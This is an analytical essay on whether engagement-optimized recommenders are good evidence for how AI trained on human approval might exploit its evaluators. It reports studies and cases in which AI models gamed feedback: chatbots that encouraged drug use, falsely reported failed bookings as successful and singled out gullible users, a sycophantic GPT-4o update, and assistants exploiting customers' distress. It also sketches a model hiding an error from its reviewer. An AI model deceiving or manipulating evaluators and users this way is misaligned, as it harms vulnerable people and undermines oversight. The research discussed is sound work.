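# Recommender engagement optimization as evidence about AI systems optimized against human evaluators: where the comparison breaks down

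## Recommenders, AI systems judged by people, and the inference from one to the other

Recommender systems are programs that select which videos, posts or products a person sees on a site such as YouTube, Facebook or Amazon. For more than a decade, companies have tuned them to hold people's attention. AI companies train language models partly on the approval of people who judge the models' answers. Some people argue that if software tuned for clicks exploited its users, then capable AI tuned for approval may exploit the people who judge it. Others argue that people may be harder to fool than this suggests, because the effects of recommenders on people look small after so much effort.

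Both readings depend on the two kinds of system being alike in the ways that matter, which is hard to judge without knowing what each one does.

### How a recommender works

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by Vendrov and Nixon, defines recommender systems as software that helps users choose among many items, usually by narrowing the options to a small set. Its central examples are the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix. Search engines and shopping sites are less central because their users type in a request.

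A video app's catalogue may hold many millions of videos, too many to evaluate carefully each time someone opens the app. A first stage called candidate retrieval, which uses little compute per video, therefore selects a few hundred. It might fetch recent uploads from channels the person follows, videos similar to ones they recently finished, and videos that people with similar histories watched. This last method, called collaborative filtering, can work using only data about who watched what, without any information about what the videos contain.

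A slower and more accurate model then ranks the few hundred videos. For each one, it predicts how likely this person is to click if the app shows it, how many minutes they will watch, and perhaps how likely they are to like it or complain. The company combines these predictions into one score using weights that its engineers choose, and those weights can change the ranking. Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click and holds those who click for four minutes, while another has a 4% chance and holds them for fifteen. The first ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by expected watch time, with 0.6 minutes to the first's 0.4.

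The app displays the top of the list, the person watches something or leaves, and the app logs what happened. Engineers retrain the models on the new logs, and the cycle repeats. The logs cover only what the app displayed, so they contain nothing about videos the person would have loved but never saw. To test a change to the ranker, engineers usually run an A/B test, in which they give the changed system to randomly chosen users and compare them with users of the old one.

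Engagement usually means the behaviour that the logs capture, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. It is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of what it wants. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) traces the weakness of this proxy to the fact that clicks and views, above all in high-volume settings, disproportionately reflect fast emotional reactions (which psychologists call System 1). A model trained on them therefore learns what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. Companies still have a practical reason to use this data. In the discussion under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, a commenter who works on Netflix's recommender pointed out that only a small fraction of Netflix users give star or thumb ratings, whereas everyone who watches leaves a viewing history. The commenter added that Netflix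 earns its money from subscriptions, not from viewing, so the commercial target varies even among recommenders.

### How a language model learns from human judgments

A language model trained only on a large body of text can continue almost any passage, but not always helpfully. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for steering it towards answers that people want. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe how developers first learn a reward function from human feedback, as a stand-in for a person's preferences, and then train the AI system to maximize it.

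To get the feedback, developers have the model write two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and a human evaluator picks the better one. (A human evaluator, here and throughout, is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output a company uses to train, select or approve that system.) Many such choices go into training a second model, the reward model, which assigns any answer a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons:

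P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. A high score means that an evaluator would probably pick the answer over the alternatives. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, so truth affects the score only as far as it affected the evaluators' choices.

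The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Pushed far enough, this tends to produce odd text that scores well and reads badly, because the reward model has never seen anything like it. Engineers therefore charge the language model for moving away from its starting point. What they maximize is roughly

average r(answer) − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

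The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have drifted from the original model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. A smaller β lets the model drift further to increase its reward, so the result depends more on the reward model being right.

This arrangement can fail at the reward model or at the evaluator. The reward model may give a high score to something that no evaluator would like. In a comment on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagined this happening to a well-meant recommender. Its designers collect as many examples of users' considered judgments as they can and train a reward model on them, but the model gives high scores to some very bad things that the examples never covered. The evaluators may also be mistaken, and a reward model that accurately predicts their judgments will then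 reward false approval, meaning an evaluator's acceptance of an output that is wrong or harmful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and that this may be because authoritative language led the people who rated the answers to approve incorrect ones.

An exploit is an output that wins attention or approval for reasons unrelated to its merit, such as a sensational thumbnail on a dull video or an answer whose authoritative tone wins approval regardless of its content. Evidence from recommenders bears most directly on exploits like these, which work on people, and less on errors in a reward model that no person would share.

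### Trained on approval, or working out how to get it

The term "evaluator-targeting AI" has two senses. Developers may have trained the system to win its evaluators' approval, or the system may work out, while it is running, what its evaluators will approve of. Much of the argument over recommenders depends on distinguishing these two senses.

Carroll and colleagues similarly distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use the word "intent" without making any claim about minds or moral status. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, because it had too little data, training or capacity to find the behaviour.

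If evaluators preferred confident answers, training made a confident tone more common, and the model can keep producing it without anything inside it that represents an evaluator. By contrast, a model whose instructions mention that the reviewer will read only the summary, and which then polishes the summary and leaves a known error in the appendix, is acting on a plan about a particular judge. If researchers told the model that a different reviewer would check the appendix, the error should move or disappear, while the confident tone would stay the same. Carroll and colleagues point to a test of this general kind, in which researchers intervene on the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence, though they also report that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

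Under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, Shah and one of its two authors disagreed about whether recommenders have ever planned in this way. The author held that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, "a small, but increasing fraction" of the total, can already generate and carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Shah replied that most systems trained this way seem mostly to repeat what worked before, though some of the largest projects, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, may be exceptions. If Shah is right, the record of recommenders mostly shows trial and error, and is a poor guide to systems that reason about the people judging them.

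The company running a recommender also selects among versions of it, which complicates the comparison. Carroll and colleagues note that even when each model optimizes only a short-term metric, the outer loop of training, retraining and tuning might push towards long-term strategies that raise profits. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a version that forms habits in its users may survive more rounds of testing than one that does not.

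### Two opposite inferences

The best-known version of the alarming inference is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Russell writes that content-selection algorithms on social media typically aim at clicks, and that they do better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than simply to show people what they like to click on. A more predictable user is easier to supply with items that get clicks. According to Russell, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and the consequences include a resurgence of fascism.

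1. Companies train simple content-selection algorithms to maximize clicks.
2. Shifting users' preferences can make users more predictable, and more predictable users yield more clicks.
3. Simple algorithms have already found this method and used it, with large effects on people.
4. A more capable system, optimized against people's responses, will find stronger methods.
5. Therefore capable AI trained to win human approval will change or mislead its evaluators, and will do so more severely than recommenders have changed their users.

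Russell's passage ends at step 4, where he invites readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Step 5, the extension that matters here, needs its own support.

No one of Russell's standing has argued for the reassuring inference, and it has no standard text. People make it in informal argument, often by pointing out that companies have extensive data for targeted advertising but still show people irrelevant ads.

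1. For more than a decade, rich companies have optimized recommenders against the behaviour of billions of people.
2. If people had large and easily found weaknesses, that effort would have found them and the effects would be large.
3. The measured gains are modest, including those in the live experiments that YouTube's researchers have published.
4. So people are hard to exploit.
5. Human evaluators are people, so capable AI optimized for their approval will find little to exploit.

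The inference's first premise is well supported, and the best support comes from Vendrov and Nixon, who were arguing for concern. They cite about a billion hours a day spent on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion on YouTube in 2019, and they describe the work of raising such numbers as one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world, with thousands of engineers behind it. Premise 2 is much weaker. It holds at most for weaknesses that a system can reach by choosing among existing items and observing what people do next. Premise 3 is ambiguous. An A/B test that compares this month's ranker with last month's measures the effect of one improvement. Many small improvements might add up to a large effect, but such a test never compares users with people who have no recommender.

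The two arguments also rest on contradictory factual claims, because one depends on recommenders having had large effects on people and the other on those effects being modest.

### How good is the evidence for Russell's claim?

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, Zach Groff (zdgroff) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, and was surprised only by the claim that this is already happening. Groff thought that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so would be negligible compared with ordinary noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

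Groff also distinguished changing what people want from changing what they know. If YouTube recommends a channel someone had never heard of, their next twenty clicks may become easier to predict, so optimizing for predictability would favor that recommendation. But the person may have the same tastes as before and simply know of a new channel that satisfies them. Groff reads Russell as claiming that preferences themselves shift, even when information is held constant.

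In the replies, a commenter called reallyeli proposed a simpler account, that people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows them more of it, and they may become more extreme as a result. On this account, the change in users' views doesn't explain why training favoured the algorithm. To tell the accounts apart, reallyeli suggested giving an algorithm a choice between an item that many people will click and one that fewer will click but that polarizes those who do. If Russell's mechanism is at work, the algorithm could choose the second. Another reply pointed to a Facebook experiment that used deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications, so at least one platform had tried a method that could in theory reward preference change. Nobody in the thread produced a study showing the effect itself. Groff said that being wrong would be quite scary, because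 it would mean people were substantially more vulnerable to current algorithms than Groff had believed.

Russell's mechanism has more theoretical than observational support. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that systems trained over long horizons have direct incentives to make users' preferences easier to satisfy, and they explore the problem in simulations. This work establishes the incentive but leaves open whether any deployed recommender has changed users' preferences in this way.

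The wider case for harm met a similar objection. Vendrov and Nixon had opened their essay by blaming recommenders for addictive software, damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. Shah checked the four links they offered as evidence. Two were news articles, one was a paper about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones and cognitive capacity and gave no reason to blame recommenders rather than, say, email. In October 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders is "quite weak and speculative". They kept their main argument that work on aligning recommenders with users' values would help with aligning much more capable AI. Asked how much of that larger problem it would solve, they guessed 1% to 10%, and said they could imagine worlds where the answer was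 0.1% or 90%. A range that wide suggests the two subjects are only loosely connected, even for people who think the link is important.

None of this shows that recommenders are harmless, and Shah said as much. Platforms keep their systems proprietary, and Carroll and colleagues observe that companies have little reason to give outsiders access for research that might demonstrate manipulation. The lack of evidence of harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if researchers had been free to study these systems.

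A more modest claim survives Groff's doubts, namely that ranking models learned that sensational wording or anger predicts engagement and promoted posts accordingly. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender companies have had to take explicit steps to push angry content and clickbait down the rankings, which fits this claim. The evidence is not conclusive, since networks of users, and the supply of and demand for such posts, probably explain part of their spread. But the claim doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. Someone can click a misleading headline, regret it, and still have the same tastes as before.

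This claim may be the more useful one for the comparison with AI systems judged by people, because a false approval also requires only a mistake at the moment of judging, not a lasting change in the evaluator. Replacing Russell's second and third premises with the observation that recommenders learned to promote clickbait because it got clicks still leaves a reason to worry about models that learn to sound authoritative because it gets approval. But the revised argument starts from a much smaller harm, so it depends more on the claim that more capable systems will do worse.

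### Choosing the reference class

Each version of the inference moves from users to evaluators, so it relies on a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. An insurer setting a premium for a nineteen-year-old taxi driver can look up teenagers or taxi drivers, and will get different answers. AI trained on approval belongs with recommenders in the class of systems optimized against human responses. It also belongs with students writing for an examiner and contractors preparing for an inspection, who do better if the judge is satisfied and have their own record of cheating and of getting caught.

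*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives a formal reason for treating recommenders and language models together. In its model, a user decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines for how long. The algorithm is rewarded for the length of engagement, while the user has a separate reward that may conflict with it. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes on average and a worthwhile one for four. If the user accepts whatever is offered, the algorithm does best by always offering the tempting item. The user has to accept the tempting item less than 40% of the time to make the worthwhile one the better choice for the algorithm, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. With each refusal, the user gives up whatever enjoyment the tempting item would have brought. Users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, while short-sighted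 users end up serving the algorithm's objective.

The mathematics also works for payoffs other than minutes. Shirali notes that the algorithm's payoff could be human approval, and that methods for training language models on approval rest on the same assumption as engagement maximization, which is that what people do or choose tracks what is good for them. Where that assumption fails, both kinds of system are pulled away from the person's interests. How far depends on the size of the gap between response and interest, which has to be observed. A ten-minute pull towards a tempting video can't be used to estimate how often an evaluator will approve a false proof.

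*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a paper on how language models and their users may reinforce one another's opinions, makes the comparison more cautiously. It calls the echo chambers of recommender systems the closest analogy to the effect it studies but warns of substantial differences, including that recommenders optimize for each user individually.

Four differences most weaken the comparison. Companies judge changes to a recommender by averages over many people, whereas an AI system may need to persuade only the person judging its work. Recommenders collect enormous numbers of quick responses, while RLHF relies on fewer, more deliberate judgments, which a reward model then extends to new answers. A recommender chooses among existing items, but a language model composes its output and can fit the wording to the reader. Finally, recommender users may change their habits and tastes over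 years of exposure, while a company can train its AI evaluators, warn them about known tricks, or replace them.

Such differences do not all favour the same side. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* treats personalization as a feature of recommenders that language models may lack. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), by contrast, warns that a model that learned one user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could tailor its persuasion to that user, whereas traditional advertising has to appeal broadly. Which side personalization favours depends on the language model and on what its developers trained it to fit.

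Differences between recommenders and AI systems judged by people can weaken both reassuring and alarming inferences from one to the other. If composing new text can influence people in ways that selecting existing videos cannot, the modest record of recommenders provides little reassurance. The success of clickbait is less alarming if a careful evaluator is much harder to fool than someone scrolling on a phone. Both conditions could hold for the same evaluator.

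## What is optimized: averages over many people or one person's verdict

Companies judge recommenders by averages over many users, so a trick that works on very few people raises a recommender's score very little. The same trick could be enough to win approval for an AI system with a single reviewer, if that reviewer is one of those few.

The differences in averages that determine whether a change ships are often small. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways of training a video recommender and gives A/B test results for each. Time spent in the app rose by about 0.3% under all three, and watch time rose by 0.1% to 0.6%.

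### One tactic, four results

The value of a tactic can depend on who encounters it. Suppose lavish praise for the reader's intelligence raises approval by 45 percentage points among the 2% of people who find it irresistible, and lowers it by 1 point among the other 98%, who find it slightly off-putting.

| Who encounters the tactic | Calculation | Change in approval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.02 × 45 − 0.98 × 1 | −0.08 |
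| Only the susceptible 2%, averaged over everyone | 0.02 × 45 | +0.90 |
| One evaluator known to be susceptible | 45 | +45 |
| One evaluator chosen at random | 0.02 × 45 − 0.98 × 1 | −0.08 (expected) |

If the company shows the tactic to everyone, approval falls slightly and the tactic fails the A/B test. It would pass if more than 1 in 46 people (about 2.2%) were susceptible. If the company shows it only to the susceptible 2%, average approval rises by 0.9 points and the company ships it. If the only evaluator is a susceptible person, approval rises by the full 45 points.

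A system with no information about its judge loses an average of 0.08 points by trying the tactic, the same as in the A/B test, so a lone judge is not always easier to exploit than a crowd. To gain from the tactic, the system needs either a sign that this judge is susceptible or more than one chance. If it can submit its work to 50 randomly chosen reviewers and needs only one of them to be susceptible, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

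Recommenders often have information about each user, so they can show sensational thumbnails mainly to people who click on them and avoid most of the loss among everyone else. The evidence from recommenders therefore includes tactics that work on small groups. But each group affects the company's results only in proportion to its size, so a 45-point effect on 2% of users moves the overall average by 0.9 points.

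### Reward models also average over people

RLHF, too, normally trains a model on many people's opinions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats pooling annotators' choices as a kind of election. In the idealized case where data is unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proved the same result for RLHF when annotators differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture.

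Suppose 55% of annotators rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival with 55% of annotators, so its average win rate is 0.55. Y beats X with 45% of annotators and Z with all of them, so its average is 0.725. The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although most annotators prefer X. This ranking by average win rate, known as Borda count, favours answers that few people object to, so an exploit that delights 2% of annotators and irritates the rest does badly. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also reduce the choices to a majority vote before training. A tactic that wins over 2% of annotators will almost never change a majority.

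Pooling many people's judgments into one score hides their disagreements. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models score two answers about as far apart when annotators disagreed over them as when they largely agreed. A developer looking only at the scores can't tell which answers only some of the annotators preferred.

Ordinary RLHF has a further protection. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that the model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses and can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. The main exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals something about them.

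RLHF with anonymous annotators is therefore much like a recommender's A/B test. Both tend to remove tactics that lose more approval than they gain, but neither stops a tactic that most people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The A/B tests looked good, and OpenAI released the update although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, citing the New York Times, reports that a version won the A/B tests because users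 returned more often.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case. Developers trained an assistant partly on a prediction of which messages would receive a "love" reaction. In a live test, these reactions rose by 9.7%, and the assistant's tone became more bubbly. When the developers gave the prediction more weight, the assistant also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

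Even a slight average advantage can greatly change a model's behaviour. If training fully optimizes the KL-penalized objective given earlier, it multiplies the odds of answer a over answer b by exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β). An answer that wins 50.9% of comparisons scores only 0.036 higher than the other answer, but when β is 0.01, training multiplies its odds by about 37.

### Training on users when 2% are exploitable

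Anonymity gives less protection when the feedback comes from users, because the person who rates the answer also wrote the message, which reveals something about them. Williams and colleagues tested what a model does with that information.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. Their four settings were:

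- **Therapy-talk.** A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use, and the exploitable users rate the chatbot highly if it encourages them.
- **Booking-assistance.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight. Users tend to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentions the error.
- **Action-advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something risky for the first time. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
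- **Political-questions.** A user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals an opinion, and rewards agreement.

In each round of training, a language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the top sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of the paired comparisons used in RLHF. The updated chatbot held the conversations for the next round.

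Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of dangerous activities, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

All users in those runs gave exploitable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy-talk, since many people would prefer an uncomfortable truth. Williams and colleagues therefore reran therapy-talk with a mixed population. The chatbot received notes about each user, which described exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

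This matches the +0.90 case in the table. Training rewarded good ratings across the whole population, and the chatbot could raise those ratings by treating 2% of users differently. It didn't need to plan this, because KTO reinforced whichever randomly sampled replies scored well, and the model could use the notes to give different people different replies. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

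The word "gullible" might have helped the model too much, so the researchers made half the users exploitable and tried other cues. When the only cue was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. The researchers also tried giving both groups identical opening messages, so the model had to talk to users to tell them apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

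Targeting that inaccurate can still raise average approval. If the hypothetical tactic above reached 75% of the susceptible 2% and 20% of everyone else, the average would rise by 0.02 × 0.75 × 45 − 0.98 × 0.20 × 1, or about 0.48 points. The error rates might differ with fewer exploitable users, but the model would not need to identify them reliably.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by adding standard safety data, but this did little in therapy-talk, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. They then tried having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

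Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of therapy-talk users were exploitable, they showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety data improved scores on these tests without fixing the behaviour. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which uses similar advice and political settings, concludes that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour depending on how researchers design the environment.

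The experiment shows that targeting can emerge, but not how often it would with real people. The booking tool always failed, and the link between risky actions and good ratings was artificial, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The models were small, and user ratings were the only reward in the main runs. OpenAI, by contrast, described a primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

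The way examples were selected may also have increased the minority's influence. The published procedure uses the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If the exploitable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply almost a third of those examples. A company that learned equally from all its users' ratings would give this minority much less weight.

### Do real users reward harmful answers?

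Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for those that might lead users to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with their own values. The most common severe risk was of distorting a user's beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

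This supports the assumption that some real users reward answers that may harm them. The evidence is only a correlation, because the same users didn't rate a safer answer to the same question. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing from up to 32 answers barely changed the rate of risky answers. The reward model favoured risky answers less than the raw ratings did, but didn't reliably score them below safer ones.

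### When the system can't tell people apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026), a follow-up, examined what happens when the model can't see which users want flattery. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an emotional-support assistant, again with simulated users. Between 0% and 50% of the users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

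After training, the model sided more often with every kind of poster. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, its rate of siding with people at fault rose by 3 to 4 points. It still distinguished people at fault from people who weren't about as well as before, but its threshold for siding with anyone was lower. Asking it to be honest made little difference. Its rate of siding with people at fault rose by 11 points for those who asked for honesty and 13 points for those who made no request.

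When the users' goals were visible during training, the model largely targeted them, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with users who were at fault but had other goals.

If the hidden-goal trend held at a 2% share, the model would side with people at fault about 0.6 to 0.9 points more often. This is an extrapolation, because the smallest nonzero share Zhang and colleagues tested was 12%. It suggests that a small minority the model can't identify slightly affects how it treats everyone, and that the severe effect on 2% of users depends on the model recognizing them.

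The experiment also shows a weakness in the table's simple arithmetic. An average protects the majority only to the extent that training captures what they dislike. A 1-point loss among most people is enough to block the tactic in the table, but in training that loss matters only if the model also produces responses those people would rate higher. Zhang and colleagues found that their model rarely produced responses that challenged the user, so the reward seldom discouraged it from siding with everyone.

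### Using one person's weakness without training on that person

A deployed assistant may not need a history of ratings to find a person's weakness. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as company chat assistants. It first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave the model hidden instructions to promote the other one. Some customers disclosed a problem and others said the opposite. In one case, a customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 travel voucher said that money was extremely tight, and the assistant used this as a reason to take the voucher.

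Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way. Across the nine open-weight models, customers who mentioned distress got such replies 6.7 percentage points more often than customers who said they were calm, and mentioning money trouble raised the rate by 10.4 points. Models were less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject than those who claimed some knowledge. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

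The hidden instructions gave the assistants their goal, and the study measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers then chose. But the assistants adapted to a person's weakness from one sentence, with no further training. An AI system that knows who will review its work might similarly tailor its output to that reviewer's weaknesses. Experiments on people are needed to find out how much more persuasive this would make the output.

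### How far to correct for averaging

The correction depends mainly on what the system can learn about its evaluator. If evaluators are anonymous and drawn from a large pool, their average response is a reasonable guide, and this difference does little to weaken the comparison with recommenders. But the average can badly understate the risk if the system knows which person will decide. In the worked example, the gain from one susceptible evaluator is 50 times the gain a company would see from targeting the whole 2%. Keeping evaluators' identities from the system removes much of that advantage.

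This correction weakens the reassuring conclusion drawn from recommenders, but it doesn't establish the alarming one. A small average gain is compatible with a highly susceptible minority but isn't evidence that one exists, least of all among people whose job is to check an AI system's work.

A small average effect can come from large changes in a few people, though it is often mistaken for a small change in everyone. Suppose all users of a video app initially watch for the same amount of time, and a new ranker raises average watch time by 0.6%. Each person may be watching 0.6% longer, or 2% of them may be watching 30% longer while the rest haven't changed. If nobody is watching less, at most 2% can have increased their viewing by 30% or more. If some people are watching less, that share can exceed 2%, because their losses can offset large gains among others.

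## How quickly and clearly each system learns what works

A system must learn what works on people before it can exploit them. Recommenders get a huge amount of feedback, but most of it records what someone did within minutes of seeing an item. AI systems trained on human judgments get far less feedback, though each judgment is about a specific answer. If recommenders have had modest effects because their feedback is slow or noisy, those effects are weaker evidence that people are hard to influence.

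### YouTube's live experiments

Most rankers predict a person's immediate response, but reinforcement learning can also credit a recommendation with what the person does later. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) adapted REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely the more reward follows it, to one of the models that select candidate videos for YouTube. A video received credit for the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours if they clicked on it, and none if they didn't. The model could therefore learn that a video tends to start a long evening of watching, but not that it builds a habit over a month.

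The logs were biased because they covered only what YouTube's existing models had recommended. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an example of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system shows the worst item most often and the best one least. With the probabilities they chose, a learner that ignores this bias recommends the best item only 4.5% of the time, while one that gives more weight to choices the old system rarely made ends up recommending the best item every time.

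Reweighting can't help with items that the old system never showed, so a recommender also has to explore by showing people items whose appeal is uncertain. Game-playing programs can explore by playing millions of games against themselves. Chen and colleagues had no realistic simulation of YouTube's users, so they could learn how people respond to a video only by recommending it to real people. Their system filled some places with the model's top choices and sampled the rest from other videos that the model rated highly. They ruled out recommending videos at random because this would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations.

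YouTube gave partly random recommendations to 5% of users. A model trained on the resulting data raised watch time by 0.07% compared with one trained on the same amount of data without random recommendations. Correcting for the bias in the logs then did not significantly change watch time, although people watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85%.

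Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested a method called SlateQ on YouTube. They replaced the ranker's prediction of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement accumulated over later visits. For three weeks, a small fraction of users received the new rankings, while the control group kept the original ranker, which engineers had already optimized heavily. Sessions in the test group consistently had more engagement time. SlateQ still included engagement only over a fixed number of days, and Ie and colleagues note that very long horizons, such as a user's lifetime value, are often a problem for any reinforcement learning method.

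All of these gains are improvements on a system that was already well tuned. The 0.85% is what one correction added to YouTube's recommender as it was that month, not the recommender's total effect on users. If a company shipped 100 changes that each raised watch time by a lasting 0.5%, watch time would end up about 65% higher, though no single test would have shown more than 0.5%. Tests of a few days or weeks may also miss slow changes in users, which Google has looked for in months-long advertising studies.

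### Learning what brings people back

Companies often care more about whether a recommendation brings someone back next week than whether it gets a click. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) tried to optimize directly for return visits at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They designed their algorithm to shorten the time between a person closing the app and opening it again.

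The time a user takes to return is known only hours or days after a session. It also depends on the day of the week, the news and how active the person already was, and it doesn't show which video in the session brought them back. To reduce the noise, Cai and colleagues compared each return time with a prediction for that session and trained separate models for heavy and light users. Their algorithm influenced the choice of videos only indirectly, by setting eight weights for combining other models' predictions, such as those of watch time and likes.

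App openings rose slowly relative to the usual method of tuning those weights, levelling off after about 100 days at a gain of 0.45%. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 0.053%. Cai and colleagues call this gain substantial because even 0.01% is statistically significant on a platform of that size.

A later retention gain at Kuaishou was also small. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that weekly retention rose by 0.021% in a test on 20% of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed. Narrower measures can change more. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, a site where people save images, with about 12 million users in each group. The test found a 0.95% to 1.42% increase in clicks on images that people had saved earlier and come back to, with larger gains over seven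 days than on the same day. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video service, where a model that planned over a whole session, which is still a short horizon, outperformed one that sought the best immediate response.

Pinterest's engineers have since turned to early signs that someone will return. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had been using the site at most one day a week. About 4% of them used it at least three days a week for the next two weeks. A model could tell these people from the rest only moderately well from one day's behaviour. Given one person from each group, it identified which was which 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

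The model still helped find signals to optimize. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth predicted more activity later, while skimming many topics predicted less after the engineers controlled for how much each person had seen. Rewarding the deeper behaviour mostly raised engagement measures by 0.1% to 0.5% in tests of about a month.

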